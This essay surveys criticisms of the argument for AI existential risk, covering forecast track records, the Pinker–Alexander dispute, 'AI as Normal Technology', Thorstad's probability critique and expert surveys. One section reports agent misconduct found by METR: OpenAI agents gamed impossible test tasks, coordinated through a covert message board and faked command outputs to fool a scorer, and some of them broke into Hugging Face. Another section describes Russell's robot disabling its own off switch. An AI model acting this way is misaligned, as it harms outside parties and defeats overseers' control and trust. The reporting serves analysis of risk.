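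In 2025, the forecasts moved to later dates, partly because a new model of AI progress put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). They moved back to earlier dates the following spring because AI was improving at programming faster than expected (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the speed their scenario predicted, and they raised this figure to about 75% in July, when more data had come in. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025, but the real figure was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's yearly revenue would reach $18 billion, and the real figure was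 about $20 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet and chose a less flattering way to average the results than they could have.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecast again in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of their 2025 scenario. Less than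 three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%.

Their model failed a test because its forecast was too slow, while critics usually accuse them of the opposite. METR's estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, and it covers only one company. If one such estimate can move a forecast by years within months, the exact date is too unreliable to plan around. The changes in both directions suggest that the forecasters respond to evidence, since people who only wanted to protect a doomsday date would have kept postponing it.

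Safety researchers also challenge each other's dates. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a testable claim and put its chances at about 6%. People can check Anthropic's prediction within months, and the scenario's account of 2027 a year later.

### How AI agents behaved in 2025 and 2026

Advocates have long predicted that AI would cheat when it could, deceive its overseers and ignore its assigned limits. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face.

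In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents apart, but they noticed traces of each other in the system they used to install software, and turned that system into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

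Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have passed by handing these in. But they had read the paper describing the test, and wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they got each flag. They spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never switched on. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had said they wanted to steal the answers.

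The attack bears out the predictions that AI would game its tests and exceed its limits. The agents recognized that their actions were out of bounds and unethical, but went ahead because they thought it would help the group. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

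The prediction about deceiving overseers was less accurate. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had really run another. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". But in every case METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. They also did not try to disguise their written reasoning, where OpenAI's staff could read the whole plan.

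Instrumental convergence implies that a system will try to keep running, but one finding goes against this. Many agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs so that others could learn how to cheat. Advocates can answer that these agents had adopted the group's goal and sacrificed their runs to serve it. That may be true, but if self-preservation and self-sacrifice both confirm the theory, it is hard to refute, as Barnett and colleagues argue.

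Advocates also deserve less credit than it may seem for predicting that AI would cheat. A participant in the Forum discussion cites a 1998 paper about a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the AI rider for moving toward a goal but forgot to penalize it for moving away, so it kept collecting the reward by riding in circles. Anyone who knew that literature could have expected more such cheating. Suppose the argument for existential risk made something like the Hugging Face attack 80% likely by now, and the skeptics' view made it 40% likely. Someone who had put the chance of serious danger at 10% should then raise it to about 18%.

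Barnett and colleagues were also partly right. In 2025 they wrote that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, and they gave cheating to please a scorer as one of two examples. The attack also took place in the middle stage they describe, and people stopped it. The events before the attack fit their theory less well. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May, about two months before the attack, and the agents went on to break into more of the company's own systems after 13 July.

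None of this shows that AI will kill everyone. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no wish to harm people. They hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period METR studied. The agreed scope of the investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something much worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on LessWrong, includes an excerpt in which one agent declined to take part because it judged the attack malicious. To cause extinction, an AI would need to be far more capable than these agents and to pursue something it was willing to kill for.

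METR's account has limits as well. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without saying so. A commenter on LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same powers as plane crash investigators. The investigators also had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the experiment, to search it. They found that it missed some of the faking.

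### The critics' own forecasts

Skeptics have made predictions too, and some of Steven Pinker's have held up poorly. According to Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker doubted in 2019, around the release of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 they both joined a debate about an error that Gary Marcus had found in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The models couldn't reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added one. Alexander expected larger models to get this right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do it the next year.

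In February 2023 Pinker pointed out that the AI of the time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". One common measure has grown exponentially since then. METR tracks the maximum length of programming task that AI can usually complete, measured by the time a human would need. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in April 2026 that this length was doubling every four to five months. Alexander also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

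Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and was attacking an opponent, so he had an incentive to pick Pinker's worst guesses. The 2019 and 2022 statements were also doubts expressed in an argument, without a probability or a deadline. But Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky for the same vagueness. They say he didn't foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems act friendly. Both criticisms seem fair, but how accurately someone predicted AI's progress doesn't settle whether they are right about its danger.

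The table scores predictions from both sides as of early December 2026. It includes only a selection of them, so the number of correct predictions on each side means little.

| Prediction | Who made it and when | Outcome | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could misuse GPT-2 for spam and fake news | OpenAI, February 2019 | Possible in tests, but no strong evidence of real misuse by November 2019 | Critics, slightly |
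| Larger models will still fail at simple sums | Pinker, 2022 | Wrong by 2023 | Advocates |
| AI is unlikely to improve exponentially | Pinker, February 2023 | Wrong for the length of programming tasks it can do | Advocates |
| AI will score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | 74.5% | Critics |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue will reach $18 billion in 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | About $20 billion | Advocates |
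| AI will game tests and leave its assigned limits | Many advocates, before 2025 | Happened at several companies | Advocates, though such cheating was known by 1998 |
| The most plausible risks already have precedents, such as cheating for reward | Barnett and colleagues, November 2025 | Fits the Hugging Face attack | Critics |
| AI has less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | Kokotajlo's model, August 2026 | Happened at Anthropic, on METR's rough estimate | Neither, since the model was too cautious |
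| "Powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027 | Anthropic | Due within months | Open |
| AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Due by the end of 2027 | Open |
| There is a 20% chance that misaligned AI disrupts normal life within a year | Shlegeris, November 2026 | Due in November 2027 | Open |
| Superintelligence built by current methods will kill everyone | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Nobody has built one | Open |

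## Criticisms that dispute the argument itself

Some critics dispute the advocates' reasoning rather than their motives or record. They deny that AI will surpass people at almost everything, that it would have a reason to seek power, or that people would fail to stop it if it did. If any of these criticisms is right, the danger is smaller than advocates believe.

### Whether intelligence can be extrapolated

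The best-known dispute about the argument's first step is between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander. On 20 September 2026, Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and wrote out his objections instead. Alexander answered them on 6 October, and Pinker replied with a long essay in November.

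Pinker's first objection is that advocates treat intelligence as a quantity that increases from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and then keeps increasing until it reaches "perfect omniscience". He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander thinks common sense is enough to answer this. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point a model will be more intelligent than people. He expects progress to level off eventually, but he sees no compelling reason for it to do so just below human level. He adds that mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar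 in rats, primates and birds. Likewise, the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets.

These correlations only partly answer the objection. AI companies have made each generation of models larger and trained it on more data, so many skills would have improved together even if they had little in common. Models could also keep improving without passing a certain limit, so the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 doesn't prove that a later model will overtake people at everything. Still, models have already overtaken most people at many tasks, and Pinker has not explained what would stop them from doing so at the rest.

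Pinker also attacks a stronger claim than the argument needs. A superintelligence only has to outperform people at virtually all mental tasks, which is far short of omniscience. An AI could become dangerous even earlier, if it beat people at AI research, hacking and persuasion but was still very bad at plumbing. Whether intelligence is a single quantity therefore matters less than either man suggests.

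His point about experiments is harder to answer. Suppose researchers in some field spend 70% of their time thinking and 30% waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would cut the total time to 30.7% of what it was, making the research only about 3.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would barely improve on that. Experiments limit progress much more in biology than in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory, or in hacking, where an attacker can test ideas on a computer. Advocates reply that a superintelligence could do enormous damage with what people already know, or could get people to run the experiments for it.

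Each gain in intelligence might also bring less power than the last. Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence led to an email exchange with Pinker, which he describes in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. Tic-tac-toe is an extreme example, because a genius can't beat a careful ten-year-old. But in chess the stronger player nearly always wins. Nobody knows which game a struggle for control of the world would be more like, and the answer probably depends on how much of the world's machinery AI was already running.

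The two sides have interpreted the same evidence differently for years. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson (2022) recalls an earlier email discussion in which Pinker, Gary Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was among those struck by the blunders, but he was also terrified of how powerful such systems would become. His example shows that a person can have a low opinion of current AI and still fear later systems.

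By November the argument had moved on to whether people would keep control. The literary scholar Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in the novelist's voice, picks out Pinker's claim that AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity is insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to give AI control of both. In Robbins's account, the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. They disagree about whether people will hand over that control, and a better definition of intelligence won't settle that.

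### Whether a superintelligence would seek power

Pinker's other main objection is to the claim that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The first question in the description of his interview with Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, is "Does greater intelligence come with a desire for power?" Pinker had answered no in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he wrote that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the end has to come from somewhere else. He argued that people crave dominance because it helped their ancestors reproduce, and that AI, which has no such ancestors, will not crave it unless someone builds the craving in.

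Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same argument in a 2019 article for Scientific American. It is also common among optimists on the Lex Fridman podcast, where Koçak and colleagues found six lines of reasoning that relied on AI being designed instead of evolved.

Advocates such as Bostrom agree with Pinker that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. But Bostrom concludes from this that a superintelligence need not be kind, while Pinker concludes that it need not be hostile. The skeptic Melanie Mitchell rejects their shared premise. In the interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she says she doesn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". If Pinker is right that goals are separate from intelligence, being superintelligent gives a system no reason to care about our values, so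 a skeptic can't consistently make both objections.

In a more careful version of Mitchell's idea, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that advocates use "intelligence" in two senses. A system that surpasses people at everything would also surpass them at reflecting on its goals, and might notice that covering the planet in paperclips is pointless. A system that is only good at finding ways to achieve a goal would pursue a pointless one, but it might not surpass people at everything. Advocates can reply that a system can understand an objection to its goal and still pursue it, just as a chess program with perfect knowledge of ethics would still try to win.

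The argument that AI systems would seek power does not assume that they crave dominance or fear death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this in a 2019 exchange with LeCun, using a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way, its expected score is 0.95 points. Disabling the off switch first raises that to 1 point, so the robot disables it.

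LeCun replied that engineers would have to be unbelievably stupid to build such a machine without safeguards, since they could simply make it lose points for interfering with people. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 for disabling the switch cuts the robot's expected score to 0.90, so the robot leaves the switch alone. But it could lock the door, copy itself to another machine or send the person with the switch on an errand. Each of these avoids the penalty unless the engineers anticipated it. LeCun expects engineers to find such gaps by trial and error while the machines are still weak. Russell doubts that anyone can list every gap in advance for a machine cleverer than its designers.

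LeCun's answer also fits the AI he wants to build better than the AI that companies sell. He favors systems with explicit objectives and guardrails written in by engineers. Developers of today's language models train them on human text and then reward good answers, without writing down a complete objective, and have to test the models to find out what they learned. Human text describes many ambitious people, and a model could learn ambition from it, so the fact that AI did not evolve is less reassuring than it seems.

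The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no desire for dominance either. They broke into another company's computers because they were trying to pass a test. This supports Russell's argument that a machine can overstep its limits without being power-hungry. It does not show that an AI with an ordinary goal would try to take over the world, which would take far more effort and might do little to help it reach that goal.

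LeCun has a second argument, for the case where some AI does turn hostile. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, he says people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, and that advances in AI spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. Roman Yampolskiy replies that people could recover from the past failures in that history. The figures given earlier fit LeCun's point about spread, since open-weight models trail the leading models by only months. But an attack might take a week, in which case even a four-month lag would be long.

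### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", the most developed alternative to the advocates' view of the future. They call AI normal because they expect people to remain in control of it and expect it to change society over decades. If they are right, AI won't suddenly surpass people and then escape their control. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

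Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the products built on them and from people's use of those products. New methods can arrive every month while hospitals and courts take years to change how they work. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their factories to give each machine its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

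Adoption has since been faster than this history suggests, but it started from a very low base. Anthropic's yearly revenue of about $65 billion is extraordinary for a company founded in 2021, though it is less than a tenth of one percent of world economic output. Revenue is a crude measure, because a cheap tool can change a lot of work, but this figure is no evidence that AI has already taken over the economy.

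The evidence from inside AI companies is worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. METR roughly estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably. Software companies have none of the licensing rules and few of the physical obstacles that slow adoption in hospitals. The feedback loop in the advocates' argument requires fast adoption only in a few AI laboratories, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about nearly every other industry and still be wrong about AI development, which matters most for this step.

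Their second claim concerns the limits of intelligence. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and they think people have gained it mostly through technology rather than bigger brains. They see AI as one more such technology, so they think people who use AI tools can keep up with AI. They make two testable predictions: AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events such as elections, especially when the human forecasters work in teams with simple software. If AI clearly beat such teams in a few years of forecasting tournaments, this part of the essay would be wrong.

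Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without making its goals perfect. Engineers can monitor it, give it only the access it needs for a task, and add fail-safes that work even if the AI misbehaves. Security staff already treat human employees this way. OpenAI used one of these measures when it isolated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The isolation failed, but Hugging Face's own defenses then worked.

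Both sides can cite this episode as evidence. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, writes about another breach, in which an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. He concludes that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the laboratories make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". Better security would have prevented much of this. Advocates agree, but they expect security to fail once AI is better at finding flaws than the people who repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to use the same AI to find and repair the flaws first. But defenders also have to install every repair, and old software in hospitals and power stations may wait years for one.

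Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that businesses won't give important tasks to AI that has not proved reliable on lesser ones, because failures are expensive and regulators punish them. The Hugging Face attack is a bigger problem for this argument, because it was an accident during testing, which market discipline does little to prevent.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and repair damage from AI. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, they expect such limits to become more intrusive and then fail, leaving everyone who relied on them unprepared. They would put defenses where the harm happens, such as in email filters that catch fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

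The small gap between open-weight and closed models supports them here, since it suggests that limits on access gain only months. Resilience has an equally serious weakness, because it relies on people surviving a failure and fixing what caused it. That works for fraud, since a bank that loses money can improve its filter, but it doesn't work for extinction. Resilience will therefore be enough for a government that thinks extinction is nearly impossible, but one that puts the risk at a few percent will also want a way to stop the most dangerous systems from being built.

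### Human frailty

Another group of critics accepts that AI could do terrible harm but blames human weakness. Developers are careless, users believe the hype, and regulators look after their friends. If people dealt with these familiar faults, the critics argue, they would not need to worry much about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in steps:

1. AI can threaten human existence only where human frailty is involved, such as carelessness, ignorance or malice.
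2. If so, people can reduce the threat by reducing the frailty.
3. People therefore can reduce the threat in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce the frailty anyway.
5. If people can reduce the threat by doing something they should do anyway, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence and AI takeover.

They think the last step is the weakest. People can't fix all their faults, so they need to know which ones could lead to a disaster, and finding out may require studying the scenarios that the critics want to leave alone. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the impossible tasks and the open channel between the agents were ordinary human errors, but someone would look for such a channel only if they had already thought about agents working together to cheat.

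The first step also has problems. Several research groups could each act with reasonable care and still publish results that are dangerous only in combination. Defenders can call this failure to coordinate a frailty too, but if every bad outcome counts as frailty, the first step is true of all technology and gives no guidance on AI.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their faults well enough. They point out that Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one leading expert must be fundamentally wrong. That is a reason to distrust human judgment about AI, including that of people who want drastic measures. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may get only one chance with superintelligence. The frailty argument can't refute this, because it doesn't cover whether superintelligence would be dangerous. It is useful for deciding which faults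 to fix now, but that is a poor reason to stop studying what might go wrong later.

### Checkpoints for intervention

Pinker gave the shortest version of another argument in *Enlightenment Now*. If people can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful, tamperproof computer, he wrote, the solution is straightforward: "don't build one." This accepts that such a machine would be dangerous but denies that people would lose control, because they would have had many chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues identify five:

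- People decide whether to build a superintelligence.
- They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs, such as energy and chips.
- They decide whether to automate the whole economy, without which it would depend on human workers.
- They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They can switch it off if it becomes threatening.

Blake Richards and his co-authors argued for the middle three in the Noema essay discussed earlier. They compared AI's need for people to people's need for oxygen-producing plants, and concluded that a superintelligence would want to preserve us. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, relied on the last one in 2016, when he suggested that people would notice if an AI were trying to destroy them and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was himself warning of an existential risk from AI, though mainly from misuse.

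Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in the four checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons systems and store copies of itself in many places. It could also make itself so useful to power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage.

This reply assumes that intelligence easily brings such abilities, which Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Traders with excellent market models still lose money, and a large AI model can run only where there are enough suitable chips, so there would be fewer places to hide its copies than to hide a computer virus. The reply is convincing for a system that surpasses people as much as people surpass chimpanzees, but much less convincing for one that is slightly better than a good team of engineers. If AI advances slowly through that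 lower level, people may have time to use the later checkpoints.

Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising, but it requires people to recognize a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for looking inside a model can give plausible but wrong explanations. Competing companies also have an incentive to play down a danger. Advocates of a pause are trying to use this checkpoint. Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer is close to what PauseAI demands, except that he thinks people will follow it without a campaign.

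Many checkpoints are reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. If each of the five had an 80% chance of stopping a disaster, independently of the others, all five would fail about once in 3,000 cases. But if there is a 10% chance that rivalry between companies or countries makes people wave AI through every checkpoint, the chance of failure is at least 10%, and a sixth checkpoint of the same kind would not bring it below that. So the number of checkpoints matters less than whether anyone can enforce one under strong pressure to continue.

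### David Thorstad and the size of the risk

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts that an AI catastrophe is possible but thinks advocates greatly exaggerate its probability. He argues this in academic papers and in "Exaggerating the Risks", a long series of posts on his blog, Reflective Altruism. Among other work, he criticizes a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who split the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

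| By 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
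| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total estimate to more than 10%. Among the report's reviewers, Thorstad put the figure at about 0.00002%, or one in five million, and Nate Soares put it above 77%. Such wide disagreement among informed readers of the same report suggests that their estimates evidently depend very little on shared evidence.

Thorstad objects most to the steps about power. Carlsmith argues that power is useful for many goals, but Thorstad thinks this doesn't establish that AI systems would probably seek enough of it to disempower everyone. Most people don't rob banks, even though money is useful for nearly every human goal. Advocates reply that most people have a conscience and would get caught, and that neither may be true of a superintelligence. But they would still have to show that a typical AI goal is worth a war with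 humanity, and the usefulness of power alone isn't enough to show that.

He also doubts that AI could improve itself explosively. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. By the early 2010s, for example, the chip industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace. AI research would slow down in the same way if the research needed for each doubling of AI's ability grew faster than the amount of research AI can do. If each doubling of ability doubles the research AI can do, progress slows when the next doubling takes three times as much research and accelerates when it takes one and a half times as much. METR's estimate suggests that AI now does a significant amount of research, but it doesn't measure how fast the remaining problems get harder.

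Thorstad's broader complaint is that the highest risk estimates have the least evidence behind them. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in 1,000 for climate change, one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in ten for AI. Scientists have studied climate change in great detail, and Thorstad argues that their findings make even one in 1,000 too high. Hardly any comparable evidence exists for AI. This pattern could mean that people overestimate risks when they have little evidence to correct them. It could also mean that AI is dangerous partly because it is new and poorly understood, so the pattern alone doesn't show that Ord's figure for AI is wrong.

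Pinker has a similar complaint. In a 2023 message posted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he accused people who fear AI of building a chain of reasoning and "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". In his November essay, which Robbins quotes, he calls estimates like Alexander's, which have ranged from one in five to one in three, "moods with decimal points".

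Long chains of steps do tend to be less likely than they feel. If six independent steps each have an 80% chance, the whole chain has a 26% chance. But splitting an argument into steps can also make the total too low, because people who consider each step separately often forget that if one comes true, the next may be more likely. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster, such as misuse.

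Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, have given much lower risk estimates than most advocates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. This supports Thorstad, but the superforecasters also underestimated AI progress. They gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard in July 2025.

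The size of the estimate matters a great deal in practice. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in the summer of 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. His colleague Timothy Gowers explains the reasoning: if mathematicians can cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they save more than eight million lives on average (Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). That cut would remove about a quarter of the whole risk on the superforecasters' figure. It would be impossible on Thorstad's figure, because the whole risk is thousands of times smaller than the cut. His figure implies an average of 1,600 deaths from AI catastrophes, too few to justify a worldwide halt.

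Thorstad also argues that a high estimate of extinction risk weakens the appeal to future generations. Suppose the risk is 10% in this century and in every later one. Humanity would then survive only nine more centuries on average, so there would be far fewer future people to save than advocates imagine. Halving this century's risk would add only about half a century to that average. Advocates who appeal to future generations must therefore believe that the risk will fall sharply after a critical period. Many do, often because they expect a safe superintelligence to prevent later disasters, but this adds an assumption to their argument. The objection doesn't affect advocates whose concern is the eight billion people already alive.

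### How often the two sides meet

Experts could disagree this much because they have judged the same arguments differently, or because many have never heard them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested the second explanation. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 answered at least part of the survey. Respondents rated their knowledge of several ideas in AI safety, then rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short text.

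Many did not know the basic ideas. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term, and only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. A third knew as little about the alignment problem.

The table shows five of the statements, which address much of what Pinker, LeCun and their opponents argue about. The averages are on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

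| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
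| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect a drive for self-preservation. The two groups differed much more on whether people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. If that is typical, Pinker and LeCun are disputing a step on which experts' views are fairly close, and experts disagree more about control. At least a fifth of the respondents must have thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. So most of these experts can't easily be classed as believers or deniers.

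People who knew the safety concepts tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

Field's data only weakly support his explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worry about AI could also lead people to read about it and learn the terms. The reading test is better evidence of whether familiarity changes opinions, and it gave Field's explanation little support. Participants hardly changed their minds whether they read Russell on alignment or an ordinary magazine article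 that didn't mention extinction, though a few minutes with one text may be too little to change anyone's mind.

The sample was small too. About 10% of the people contacted replied, only 87 reached the last third of the survey, and the published percentages imply that about eight respondents were safety researchers. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship program that funded the study. People interested in AI safety may also have been more willing to answer. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the other respondents about some standard machine learning methods.

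Koçak and colleagues looked for the exact points on which people who know the arguments disagree. Their study, first released in December 2025, covers 493 episodes of the Fridman podcast, up to March 2026. Using language models, they identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They compared almost every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, and 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. On AI companions, the figure was only 26%, because the two sides were often talking about different things.

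Forecasts caused more disagreement than their share of the premises would suggest. They made up 11% of the premises on existential risk but 26% of the root disagreements, while facts made up 39% of the premises and only 19% of the root disagreements. The guests mostly accepted the same facts about today's AI and disagreed about what would follow from them. The most common type of pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would have goals with no place for people. The most common reply was that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon.

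These guests never debated each other in the study, and some of the contradictions might have disappeared in a real conversation. The language models also had to supply many premises that speakers left unstated, including over 40% of the premises about values. Two people checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the models seem to have summarized the speakers fairly. The models' classifications of the disagreements are harder to check. Podcast guests may also give reasons in public that differ from those that convinced them.

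When the two sides do meet, they tend to understand each other better but still disagree. In a Forecasting Research Institute project published in 2024, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent about eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' stayed close to 0.1%. Both groups expected some events before 2030 could change their minds, but they disagreed more about the longer term, which no experiment can yet test.

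In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors, who hold almost the opposite view of the future. The five agreed that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should put today's AI in charge of critical systems, and that companies should be more open about what they build. They also agreed that a superhuman AI arriving soon would not be a normal technology, but disagreed about whether one was likely to arrive soon.

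Few experts have made that kind of effort, and some who are now making it started out unsure. Gowers used to worry more about climate change than about AI, and he knew he had thought much less about extinction. He joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute anyway, because he wanted to find out how worried he should be.
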